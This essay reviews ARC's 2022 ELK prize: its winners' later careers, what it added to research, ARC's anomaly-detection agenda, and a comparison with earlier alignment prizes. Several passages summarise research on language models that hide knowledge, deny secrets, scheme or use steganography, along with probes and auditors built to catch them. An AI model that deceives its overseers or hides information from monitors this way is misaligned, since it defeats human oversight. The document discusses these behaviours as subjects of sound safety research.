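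By the end of the year Marks was also writing about student AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT. Bergal and colleagues report that in January 2023 he received $26,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for three people to spend three weeks reviewing alignment research agendas. After his doctorate he did postdoctoral research on how language models work internally. He now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which works on honesty, auditing models for misalignment, and better oversight.

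Marks went from number theory to leading a team whose subject is close to ELK. The prize was an early step, but MATS may have mattered more, since it gave him thirteen weeks of research under a mentor. The prize may also have helped him get into MATS. The seven mentors included Xu, who judged the contest, and Barnes, who won a prize in it, and Xu would probably have remembered Marks's proposal because it received the most money in the first round. But as a Harvard mathematician interested in alignment, Marks was a strong applicant anyway, and his MATS profile has nothing about the prize.

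### An astrophysicist and a software engineer

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize together for proposing to compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it. Jermyn was a research fellow at the Flatiron Institute from 2019 to 2022 and built computational tools to model how stars evolve, according to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*. He then worked independently on AI interpretability and safety. The Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD* lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. He has also published on biophysics and materials science.

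Schiefer came from computer science. The Org's *Nicholas Schiefer*, a profile on a site that collects organization charts, lists him as an iCloud engineer at Apple until August 2020, then as a research assistant at MIT until August 2022, and at Anthropic from May 2022. The MIT and Anthropic dates overlap, so they may not be exact. His publication list, *Nicholas Schiefer*, includes papers from 2023 and 2024 on flattery and deception in language models, which supports the change of field.

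If the May date is right, Schiefer started at Anthropic about three months after the contest stopped taking entries. An employer can hire someone that quickly, but he may well have been talking to Anthropic before he submitted anything to ARC. In that case, he would have taken the job regardless of the contest.

Jermyn's fellowship ended in the year of the contest, so he needed a new position anyway and was probably already considering what to do next. But that would also have made him easier to influence than someone in the middle of a long contract. Other people may have influenced him too. He and Schiefer had both studied at Caltech, possibly at the same time, and Jermyn later wrote a series of posts on predictive models with Evan Hubinger, another of the 2022 MATS mentors.

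### A research question taken from a counterexample

Hoagy Cunningham's later work is linked to the contest by subject as well as timing. He won a prize for a proposal to reward answers that help another AI. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s published objection to this kind of proposal was steganography, in which an AI hides information in its answers. In October 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $20,000 for six months of research on preventing steganography "in interpretable representations using multiple agents". An entrant, possibly Cunningham himself, had suggested something very similar in a comment on ARC's results post. The idea was that if several agents each hide information in their own way, trainers might be able to remove whatever the agents' answers don't have in common.

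Cunningham is the clearest case of a winner continuing with a problem from the contest, though he seems to have worked on it for only about a year. He became a MATS fellow and, with Ewart and colleagues, used sparse autoencoders, a method for separating the concepts that a neural network mixes together internally. By May 2024 he was at Anthropic, whose paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to a much larger model. Jermyn was also an author of that paper. What Cunningham did before the contest is unknown, so he may have been new to alignment or have followed it for years.

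At least four winners have therefore worked at Anthropic, twice as many as at ARC. The friend who moved to Berkeley after an invitation to work on ELK also joined Anthropic. A March 2025 post about auditing language models for hidden objectives lists Marks, Jermyn and Cunningham among its 19 authors. Anthropic is far larger than ARC, which has five full-time researchers, so it would probably have hired more of the winners even if ARC had tried hard to keep them. ARC and its funders paid to find and encourage these people, but much of their later work was for a company.

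### Winners who already knew the field

Dmitrii Krasheninnikov won $10,000 in the first round. He had already worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, during and after his master's degree. In 2019 he published a paper with Rohin Shah, one of the six people who reported their hours on ELK, about inferring people's preferences from the state of the world around them. He also spent a year on robotics at Sony. He is now a doctoral student at Cambridge, still working on AI safety. The prize may have encouraged him or helped him financially, but it can hardly have recruited him to a field in which he had published three years earlier.

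Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Scott Viteri had also been following the ELK discussion before the contest. The Alignment Research Center had already responded to ideas from Kumar and Maxwell, and a comment by Viteri had helped Dalrymple win an earlier prize. This doesn't show what jobs the three had. Hilton and Barnes had both worked at OpenAI.

The evidence about several other winners covers only the period after the contest. James Lucassen works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, on subjects including scheming and deception by AI systems, according to MATS's *James Lucassen*. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether explanations of a language model help people or other models predict its behavior. Edmund Mills was the first author, and Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI, was a co-author. Mills's current workplace is unknown.

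The Long-Term Future Fund also supported two winners about whom little else is clear. Simon Skade received $35,625 in August 2022 for three months of independent study to understand the alignment problem better and publish what he learned, which suggests he was still new to the field. Derek Shiller received $11,000 in July for an academic project on digital consciousness, a subject related to alignment. The fund also gave $2,000 in April to a Kevin Wang for a project at AI Safety Camp, a research program for people entering the field, but the name is too common to tell whether he is the prize winner.

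In the summary table, "not found" means that a search turned up nothing reliable. "Not traced" means that the person's career has not yet been checked, so it isn't evidence that they left the field or were never in it.

| Awardee | Position when the contest opened | Latest position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Marks | Doctoral student in mathematics, Harvard | Leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team | Marks; MATS |
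| Adam Jermyn | Astrophysics fellow, Flatiron Institute | Technical staff, Anthropic | Simons Foundation; Hertz Foundation |
| Nicholas Schiefer | Research assistant, MIT | Technical staff, Anthropic | The Org |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Not found | Anthropic in 2024 | Templeton and colleagues |
| James Lucassen | Not found | Technical staff, Redwood Research | MATS |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | Exact position not found, already in AI safety | Doctoral student in machine learning, Cambridge | Krasheninnikov |
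| Jacob Hilton | Probably OpenAI | Vice president of research, ARC | His MATS biography; ARC's staff list |
| Beth Barnes | Not found, had worked at OpenAI | Not found after leading ARC's evaluations project in 2022 | ARC's 2022 job advertisement |
| Ramana Kumar | Not found, had already proposed ideas for ELK | Not found | Alignment Research Center |
| John Maxwell | Not found, had already proposed ideas for ELK | Not found | Alignment Research Center |
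| Scott Viteri | Not found, had already commented on related ideas | Not found | Alignment Research Center |
| Edmund Mills | Not found | Not found after a 2023 paper on explaining language models | Mills and colleagues |
| Simon Skade | Not found | Not found after a 2022 grant to study alignment | Bergal and colleagues |
| Derek Shiller | Not found | Not found after a 2022 grant on digital consciousness | Bergal and colleagues |
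| Victoria Krakovna | Not found | Not found | None |
| Kevin Wang | Not found | Not found | None |
| Andreas Robinson, Carl Shulman, Curtis Huebner, Gabor Fuisz, Gary Dunkerley, James Payor, Mary Phuong, Stefan Schouten, Vikrant Varma, Bryan Chen, Maria Shakhova, Thane Ruthenis, Abram Demski, Nate Thomas, Oam Patel, Holly Mandel | Not traced | Not traced | None |

At least eight of the 32 awardees (25 percent) have held a research job or a doctoral place in AI safety since the contest: Marks, Jermyn, Schiefer, Cunningham, Lucassen, Krasheninnikov, Hilton and Barnes. If Mills's paper and Skade's funded study are included, at least ten (31 percent) did some work in the area. Tracing more people could raise both counts.

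Only three of the eight, Marks, Jermyn and Schiefer, have documented earlier careers in other fields. Krasheninnikov, Hilton and Barnes had already worked on AI, so at most five of the eight were new to it.

The table lists nobody who clearly stayed outside AI safety, which is almost certainly a result of the search method. Researchers who remain in the field have MATS profiles, appear on Anthropic's papers and post on alignment forums under the same names that ARC published. A winner who went back to teaching mathematics or writing software would be much harder to connect with the contest. The full profiles therefore come disproportionately from people who built careers in alignment.

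### How many were newcomers

Three of the nine people whose starting point is known, or 33 percent, were newcomers, meaning that their work before the contest was outside AI safety. These were Marks, Jermyn and Schiefer. Krasheninnikov, Hilton and Barnes were already in AI, and Kumar, Maxwell and Viteri had at least taken part in earlier discussions. If only a job or course of study counts as a starting point, and not earlier discussion, newcomers were three of six, or 50 percent. Skade was probably a newcomer too, which would raise both figures a little.

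Between 3 and 26 of the 32 awardees (9 to 81 percent) were new to the field. The low figure assumes that everyone whose earlier work is unclear was already in the field, and the high figure assumes that they were all new.

The upper figure is probably too high. Four other awardees entered with people who had earlier ties to the field: Krakovna and Varma with Kumar, Thomas with Barnes, and Mandel with Hilton. People often form teams with colleagues, so these four may have had earlier ties too. If they all did, newcomers were at most 22 of 32, or 69 percent, which is still consistent with either view of the contest.

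The first round is a better test because its list is short and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the amounts. Of the $70,000 awarded, half went to Krasheninnikov, Viteri and Hilton, who had earlier ties to AI safety or to ARC. That half includes the $5,000 that Hilton won with Mandel. Marks won $20,000, and the remaining $15,000 went to Maria Shakhova and "P", whose backgrounds are unknown. Karnofsky, who also had earlier ties, submitted proposals that would have earned another $15,000. Including his proposals, people with such ties produced work worth $50,000 out of $85,000, or 59 percent.

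So at least in its first two weeks, the contest mostly rewarded people who already had some connection to the subject. Later entrants may have been different, because people who followed ARC's work would have heard of the contest sooner and needed less time to read the report, while a complete outsider might have needed until February. The largest prize went to a newcomer, which suggests that outsiders had a real chance.

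The three known newcomers to alignment already had research experience. Marks was well into a Harvard doctorate, Jermyn had a doctorate in astronomy, and Schiefer had a master's degree in computer science from MIT. This fits Karnofsky's view that a technical background mattered but a background in alignment did not. His own success without technical training is unusual among the winners whose education is known.

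### Would they have entered anyway?

A list of careers cannot show what the winners would have done without the contest. Suppose ten newcomers won prizes and seven were working on alignment three years later. If five of the seven would have been doing so anyway, the contest added two researchers; if only two would have, it added five, but the list of careers would be the same.

Many of the awardees would probably have entered alignment research without the prize, because they already had the ability and the interest. ARC chose winners for their ability to do this kind of work, and only people with some interest in alignment would spend days on ARC's long report.

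The field was also growing quickly. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund averaged 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The fund also supports work on pandemics and forecasting, so these figures aren't a count of alignment researchers, but many of its 2022 grants went to people learning about AI safety or starting research in it.

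Funding was also easier to get that year. The fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 and estimated that 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met them. Skade and Cunningham both received their grants before the change. Winners who moved into alignment in 2022 therefore did so when many others were doing the same and funding was unusually generous.

Before-and-after figures can be misleading about a program's effect. In another program, an introductory alignment course in 2022, the share of participants working on AI safety later rose from 5 percent to 37 percent, according to *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024). The course may deserve much of the credit, or it may have attracted people who were about to change careers. The same uncertainty applies to Marks and Jermyn, and the evidence for the ELK prize is weaker because we know where so few of the winners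 worked beforehand.

ARC's contest may also have made more difference than it would have a year later. It opened months before the first full-scale MATS program. When MATS began, junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research, and many relied on informal mentors they had met at conferences or cold-emailed. For someone without contacts in Berkeley, a public problem with replies from professional researchers may have been one of the few options that winter.

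Winning could then help someone get a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund wanted evidence that applicants had the skills for their projects, and would accept past experience, credentials or a remarkable application. A prize from ARC is the kind of credential that someone changing fields otherwise lacks. Four winners (Marks, Cunningham, Skade and Shiller) received a total of $92,625 from the fund within a year of the contest, though part of Marks's grant was for two other people. Other winners may be among the grantees the fund listed anonymously or left out at their request. These grants don't show that the prize influenced the fund's decisions, but the prize was at least useful evidence for an applicant to have.

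Perhaps the contest's most likely effect was that some people entered the field sooner. If Jermyn would have moved to AI safety a year later without it, the contest should be credited with one year of his work rather than his whole career at Anthropic. That year might still be worth more than ARC paid for the proposal, especially in a small field. The contest probably did almost nothing to speed up Krasheninnikov's entry.

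### The entrants nobody can follow

The people who received honorable mentions are the best available comparison group for the prize-winners, because the line between the two was blurry and entrants close to it might have had nearly equal ability. If the prize-winners later entered alignment much more often, the prize would be a plausible reason.

ARC presumably still has their names, because it paid them, but even with the names the groups would be small. Suppose about half the members of each went on to work in alignment. With 32 prize-winners and 24 honorable mentions, the standard error of the difference between the two shares would be

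√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 32 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.135,

or 13.5 percentage points. The difference would have to be about 26 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The real comparison would be weaker still, because one should leave out people who were already in the field, and at least one person, "P", had proposals in both groups.

This comparison would also measure only the effect of winning more money and recognition. People with honorable mentions had also read the report, tried the builder-breaker method and perhaps got advice from ARC. If the contest recruited people mainly by getting them to do these things, both groups would have benefited equally, and comparing them would show no effect.

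The entrants who received nothing are a larger gap in the record. If about 160 people entered, 34 won or would have won prizes, and up to 24 others received honorable mentions, then roughly 100 received nothing. If eight of them later took research jobs in AI safety, they would equal the number of prize-winners now known to have done so. The contest could therefore have recruited as many people among rejected entrants as among winners without the published results showing it.

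It is also possible that hardly any of the 100 went further. Winning would then look important, but that could be because ARC picked the people most likely to succeed or because its rejections discouraged others who would have done well. To tell which, someone would have to ask the rejected entrants what their plans were before they entered and what they did next.

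## What the contest added to research

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) read all of the proposals and announced the results in March 2022. It wrote that several submissions contained "perspectives, tricks, or counterexamples" that were new to it. Most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and entrants converged on the same ideas more than it had expected.

ARC's admission that most entries covered familiar ground carries more weight than its praise, because an organizer has reasons to be polite about its own contest. ARC didn't say which ideas were new. Marks's penalty on answers that change sharply is an obvious candidate, since ARC paid more for it than for any other first-round proposal, but ARC noted that Taylor and colleagues had discussed a similar intuition. A forum moderator who later recommended one of ARC's posts knew of no new proposal that anyone had found incredibly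 promising. The moderator wasn't a contest judge, but the remark is consistent with ARC's decision not to award a $50,000 prize.

When a reader of the results asked about ARC's progress on ELK, Xu replied that ARC didn't know how to solve it but was making rapid progress. He thought that ARC, after about nine months of work, had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but had found no fundamental obstacle and still had several approaches to try. He put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three. He also thought ARC was on track to meet its report's forecast of significant progress within a year toward either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

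More than four years later, ARC still has no worst-case solution. This is only weak evidence against Xu's one-in-three estimate, which had no deadline and allowed for failure. The one-year forecast is easier to judge. By the end of 2022, ARC had a new plan, but Christiano thought there was a good chance that one of its main steps was impossible. The plan counts as significant progress toward a solution only if it works, and ARC hadn't shown why the problem was hard either.

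### Looking for the normal reason

Christiano set out the plan in November 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would first find out why the predictor usually predicts that the camera will show a diamond, instead of training a reporter on people's answers. In ordinary cases, the reason might be that light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the predictor predicts the same picture in a new case, an algorithm would check whether the same reason applies. If a robber swaps in a perfect-looking fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the usual reason for it no longer holds. People wouldn't need to know in advance what kind of trick to look for, an advantage that Xu discussed on AXRP in 2023.

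A model may have several reasons for the same forecast, and the training cases may include some tampering. Suppose that in 90 percent of training cases the diamond appears on camera because nobody tries to steal it, in 9.5 percent because a lock stops a thief, and in 0.5 percent because of tampering that people missed. The researchers assume only that tampering explains at most 1 percent of the cases. The algorithm considers every set of reasons that covers at least 99 percent, and raises an alarm if any of them fails to explain the new case. The absence of thieves and the lock together cover 99.5 percent without tampering, so a tampered picture sets off the alarm. A theft stopped by the lock doesn't, because every set that reaches 99 percent includes the lock.

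The method has trouble when a legitimate explanation is also rare. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 99 percent of cases, and a working lock and camera tampering account for half a percent each. The absence of thieves is then a sufficient explanation on its own, so the algorithm flags a successful defense just as it flags a hacked camera.

As a possible remedy, Christiano suggested using two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the nearest shared cause of their readings. After a successful defense, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe, whereas after a theft they give normal readings because the robber decided to tamper with both. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it knew what its explanations would look like.

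The plan depends on stating a reason precisely enough for a computer to use. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for a mathematical version of the rough arguments people use when they can't prove something. Such arguments often treat two quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection.

Twin primes, which are primes two apart such as 11 and 13, show how this works. Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If *n* being prime had no bearing on *n* + 2, the share of numbers that begin a pair would be about

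1 ÷ 13.8² ≈ 1 in 190.

But large primes are all odd, so if *n* is prime then *n* + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The estimate becomes 1 in 95, and someone who notices another connection can revise it again. The three authors wanted an algorithm that makes such revisions in response to good arguments but not spurious ones, and they presented finding one as an open problem. For a neural network, the connections would be the structure it acquired in training.

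### Where the plan came from

ARC came up with this approach itself, before the contest. Christiano writes that examining the reasons for a model's consistency was already the top candidate in the ELK report, and that ARC then shifted to it almost entirely. He credits Redwood Research with another way of defining an explanation, and two other groups with a test problem, but mentions no contest entry. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" emphasizes that ARC didn't invent the presumption, and credits the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in nearly the same form in 2012.

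The contest may still have helped ARC decide which strategies to drop. ARC narrowed its work from many strategies to one in the same year that it read 197 proposals, and seeing so many regularizers fail for the same few reasons could have made that choice easier, though Christiano doesn't give this as a reason. Some winners kept up with the work. Kumar and Varma, who had shared a prize, both commented on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) when Christiano posted it on the Alignment Forum.

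Two years later, Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reviewed all of the Alignment Research Center's most significant publications, but did not include the contest results among them. He wrote that most of the approaches in the ELK report were alternatives "that we are no longer pursuing", and the winning entries had mostly extended approaches of that kind. Hilton had won two prizes in the contest himself, so he is unlikely to have left it out because he didn't know about it.

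### ARC's bet in 2026

ARC has since adopted a more concrete target. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Neyman describes the aim of estimating what a neural network will do more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone testing random inputs would need roughly 10¹⁸ of them to measure the risk. Someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results:

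10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Neyman doesn't expect real networks to be this simple. An explanation of one might be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people, so ARC wants an algorithm that can use the explanation without anyone having to understand it.

The results so far are mixed. Hilton reported that a method inspired by ARC's ideas estimated rare outputs of small language models better than simple sampling, but no better than methods that search for inputs causing those outputs. ARC now has an algorithm that beats sampling at estimating the average output of wide networks with random weights, but it breaks down as the networks get deeper.

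In June 2026 ARC launched a contest to improve that algorithm. A footnote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the problems from ARC's earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". The footnote doesn't name ELK. If it covers the ELK prize, "pedagogical" fits better than "less central", because ELK was the center of ARC's agenda in 2022.

Anomaly detection, the part of the plan closest to the vault problem, has made much less progress. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also from June 2026, Winer lists it as optional and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". He says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't explain how it would work.

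One argument in Winer's account also appeared in the contest. ARC had defeated several entries by imagining a reporter with scrambled workings, and Winer expects scrambling to make some fully trained networks hopeless to analyze in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch a network throughout training and record each new structure as it forms. But the argument comes from cryptography, and ARC itself used it against the entrants in 2022, so ARC did not adopt it from an entrant.

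Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that he thinks neural networks very likely have good explanations, but that there is less than a 50 percent chance that finding them is practical. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

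Others doubt that the method would find the explanations that matter. In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant couldn't see how the method would reliably explain an AI's hidden scheming without also spending effort on countless irrelevant details. Someone who had returned to ARC wrote in the same discussion that ARC had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

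The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still calls ELK the high-level agenda in a job advertisement for people who could start by the end of 2026, and presents heuristic reasoning as a way to solve ELK. But ARC dropped most of the strategies that contestants had tried to improve.

### What the winners studied next

Several prize-winners went on to study what language models know. Oam Patel coauthored a 2023 paper on inference-time intervention, which tries to get truthful answers from a model by changing its internal activity as it responds. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) cites that paper.

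In their study of the geometry of truth, Marks and Max Tegmark found that language models represent truth and falsehood linearly, according to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026). A model's internal values can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If truth is represented linearly, some direction in that space separates the points for true statements from those for false ones. Researchers can find that direction with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal values.

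Stefan Schouten studied whether such directions stay the same when the surrounding text changes, and concluded that they are sensitive to context. Vikrant Varma worked on the difficulty of discovering knowledge without labeled examples. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) cites both papers and tries to improve the best-known method of this kind, by Collin Burns and colleagues, which looks for an internal pattern that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Both truth and the beliefs of any reasonably consistent person fit this description, so a search for consistency alone could find a human simulator.

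Marks was later the last-named author on an experiment that more closely resembles the vault scenario. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then gave an AI auditor various tools for guessing the secret.

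The tools that worked best in every setting relied on prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of a reply and lets the model continue. Prefilling requires no access to the model's internal workings. ARC had expected a solution to depend on such access, but it was considering the worst case, and these models had learned only to keep one secret. A strategy that would have done badly in the contest can still work well on the models of 2025.

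None of this work is known to use an idea from a contest entry. Marks's entry was about how a reporter's answers should change when the world changes slightly, while his work with Tegmark was about where a model represents truth. Cunningham's grant to work on steganography comes closest to an exception, since steganography was ARC's objection to his type of proposal.

The shared interest probably owes more to ARC's report than to the contest. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, started an ELK project that took its problem from Christiano and colleagues and its method from Burns and colleagues. Its description of the project doesn't mention the contest. ARC had published the report weeks before it offered any prizes, so researchers could have found the problem without the contest. The contest must have brought the report some more readers. That could be its largest contribution to research,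 but citations can't show how many of the people who cite the report first read it because of the prize.

### Finding out what models know in 2026

EleutherAI built one of the most useful test cases. Its *MAD research update* describes "quirky" models trained to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Bob's rule sometimes gave the right answer, but its errors were systematic. Linear probes could recover the correct answer from a model's internal activations even when the model gave Bob's wrong one. The setup is a small version of the ELK problem because the model has knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Researchers can also use it to test whether they can detect the switch from Alice to Bob as an anomaly.

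Eliciting knowledge from quirky models is still much easier than the contest problem. The researchers know the right answers, so they can check the probe, and there is no evidence that translating a quirky model's knowledge is harder than imitating a person. Christiano had warned in 2022 that existing models don't pose hard cases of ELK, so he recommended experiments on anomaly detection instead.

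Probes can be quite accurate in favorable conditions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a language model from Meta. The reproduced probe caught 86.7 percent of deceptive responses in a set of role-playing scenarios when its threshold was set to flag 1 percent of ordinary responses.

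The probe's usefulness depends on how common deception is. Among 10,000 ordinary responses and 100 deceptive ones like those in the test, it would raise about 100 false alarms and 87 correct ones. That could be accurate enough for choosing which responses a person should read, but not for acting on alarms automatically. The study's main subject is a more natural test, using Chinese models that censor facts they appear to have learned.

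The evidence is mixed on whether probes work outside their training conditions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalize reasonably well with limited supervision and calls them a promising approach to ELK. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes one way they can fail. If a probe learns only from cases where the model follows its instructions, the data may not distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribe. The probe can then fail in a new situation, even though a different linear probe could still have read the truth from the same model. ARC had described the same ambiguity in the training data for its reporter.

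Researchers have also tested anomaly detection in experiments, with modest success. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) concludes that current techniques may be effective where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. The current techniques use signals from inside the model and don't need the formal explanations that ARC is still looking for.

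By late 2026, researchers can often extract knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's ordinary answers, if they have some way to check what they extract. Nobody has a method they can trust when people can't check, which was the problem the contest posed.

### The value of a list of failures

The contest found no solution, but it may still have shown which approaches don't work. ARC sorted about 90 percent of the submissions into a small number of families and published an argument against each family. Someone with a new idea can look it up among these families and learn within an hour which argument they would have to overcome.

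The convergence that disappointed ARC could make the list more informative. Suppose that a simple solution exists and that each entrant had a 2 percent chance of finding it. If 160 people worked independently, the chance that all of them would miss it is

0.98¹⁶⁰ ≈ 4 percent.

Their failure would then be good evidence that ELK has no solution that easy to find, which is consistent with Xu's remark about simple tricks. But the entrants read the same report and followed the same advice, and some discussed their ideas over dinner. If their work was equivalent to only 20 independent attempts, the chance of missing the solution rises to 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, and their failure is very weak evidence. ARC's advice probably improved the average proposal but made the overall search less thorough.

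Later research gives the list some support. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the argument behind many of ARC's counterexamples. If a training strategy doesn't favor some robustly capable agents over others, it may produce one that simulates its evaluators, even when their evaluations during training are always correct. A strategy can avoid this result only by favoring honest agents in some other way, as the contest's regularizers were meant to do. However, the paper credits the original ELK report, which was finished before anyone entered the contest, with informally discussing many of the core difficulties.

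The list also applies to at least one recent method. Some contestants proposed training a model on judgments from increasingly careful evaluators, labeling each judgment with the evaluator's level, and then asking for a level higher than any in the training data. ARC replied that the model would probably learn to predict how the training data came about at each level, so its answers might mean nothing at a level that the training process could never have produced.

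*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a similar idea. It trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, then tries to draw on the model's knowledge of an ideal evaluator when people use it. The paper takes its account of direct translators and human simulators from ARC's report. To answer ARC's old reply, researchers would have to show that the model's idea of an ideal evaluator follows the truth and doesn't merely extend the pattern of the imperfect ones. Even if there is a worst-case counterexample, an experiment might well find that the model's idea follows the truth often enough to be useful.

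The main weakness of the list of strategies and counterexamples as a scientific result is that a counterexample proves only that a strategy could fail in an imagined world. ARC also had doubts about some of its own counterexamples. A researcher who treated every strategy on the list as ruled out might abandon one that works on real models, as probes and prefilling sometimes do.

It is also unclear how much of the list exists because of the contest. ARC had already considered most of the approaches and could have written up its objections without one. The contest gave it a reason to do so, a few additional tricks and counterexamples, and some evidence that it hadn't overlooked anything obvious. This contribution to research was real but small. It might have been larger if ARC had published the proposals themselves, but it summarized only the main families and left entrants to post their own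 work. Anyone looking for a missed idea in the remaining 10 percent can therefore read only the proposals that entrants chose to post.

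## How the prize compares with other contests and entry routes

Before the ELK prize, Christiano helped fund the AI Alignment Prize and organized it with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. The contest ran for four rounds in 2017 and 2018 and paid for good articles on any alignment topic. It appealed to much the same readers as the ELK prize, so it gives some idea of the response ARC could have expected.

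### A contest that shrank

According to *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano received more than 40 entries in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, far more than they had hoped for, and tripled the prize money to $15,000. Interest then fell. Sempere's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the figures for each round, shown here with the ELK totals.

| Contest | Entries | Winners | Awards | Awards per entry |
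|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, November–December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| Second round, to March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| Third round, April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| Fourth round, July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| ELK prize, January–February 2022 | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honorable mentions | $274,000 | $1,391 |

The four rounds add up to $60,000, although Sempere gives the total as $50,000.

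The fourth round paid more per entry than the ELK prize did, yet it drew only 10 entries. Entrants couldn't know in advance how few rivals they would have, but they could make a good guess from the third round. So the amount ARC paid can't be the whole reason that so many people tried ELK.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) ended their prize in their last *Announcement* because participation had slowed from round to round. Slepnev explained in the comments that novelty had attracted people at first and that he had no good ideas for making the contest grow. He considered the prize small in money and prestige, and said nobody would do good safety work "just for a chance at 5K dollars". He suspected that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. The ELK prize is a partial counterexample. Its minimum award was also $5,000, and plenty of people worked for a chance at it, though most of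 them came up with ideas ARC already knew.

Another reader felt in the second round that the winning entries were more polished than anything they could hope to write, and guessed that about 30 early entrants had given up for this reason. Someone who worked on LessWrong couldn't find a winner among the 16 awards who had a full-time project outside alignment. The winners either worked on alignment already or had financial support that gave them the time. This person hadn't entered because they had a job and expected a winning entry to take about a month.

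That observation was slightly too strong. A third-round winner replied that, while doing research on molecule design and finishing coursework, they had spent perhaps 5 to 10 hours a week on their idea over a few months, thinking about it on walks and in boring classes. Vanessa Kosoy, who won $7,500 according to the third-round results, said she probably would not have written her essay without the prize, or would have written it much later, because she was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems. A prize may therefore lead even an established researcher to write something they otherwise wouldn't.

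One fourth-round winner, Abram Demski, later won an ELK prize too. He shared the earlier award with Scott Garrabrant for a series of posts on AI agents that are part of the world they reason about. This lowers the maximum number of newcomers among the 32 ELK awardees from 26 to 25.

Slepnev concluded from the discussion that money would do more good by bringing new people into the field than by rewarding the best work. He wrote that beginners "need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes" and suggested a flatter subsidy for studying and mentoring. The LessWrong worker had suggested smaller prizes for good efforts that failed. ARC did something similar in 2022 by paying $1,000 for good proposals it could already defeat, though it hasn't said whether the idea came from this discussion.

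Another commenter thought the organizers had given up too soon. The commenter argued that capable outsiders would spend months preparing to compete only after they had seen prizes offered steadily, which might take more than a year, so the first rounds were bound to reward people who would have done the work anyway. ARC held the ELK prize only once, which gave outsiders even less reason to plan ahead.

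### Why ELK drew more entries

An ELK entrant had a much smaller task than someone writing an article for the earlier prize. ARC had already chosen the question and worked through several answers, and it accepted proposals on a short template. Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours in total, while the LessWrong worker had expected to need a month. ARC also offered to comment on outlines, so people could find out early if they were wasting their time.

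The earlier prize went to the best entries in each round, whereas ARC judged each proposal against a list of counterexamples, so a strong rival didn't reduce anyone else's chance of winning $5,000. The overall odds were no better, since the earlier prize had 17 awards for 99 entries (17 percent) and ARC's 32 full prizes equaled 16 percent of its proposals. But entrants could check their ideas against ARC's list, and those whose ideas handled the counterexamples had good reason to be more confident than the average entrant.

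Karnofsky's public encouragement probably also helped, because he was a well-known funder telling people without a background in alignment to try. The honorable mentions can't have attracted the early entries, because ARC added them later.

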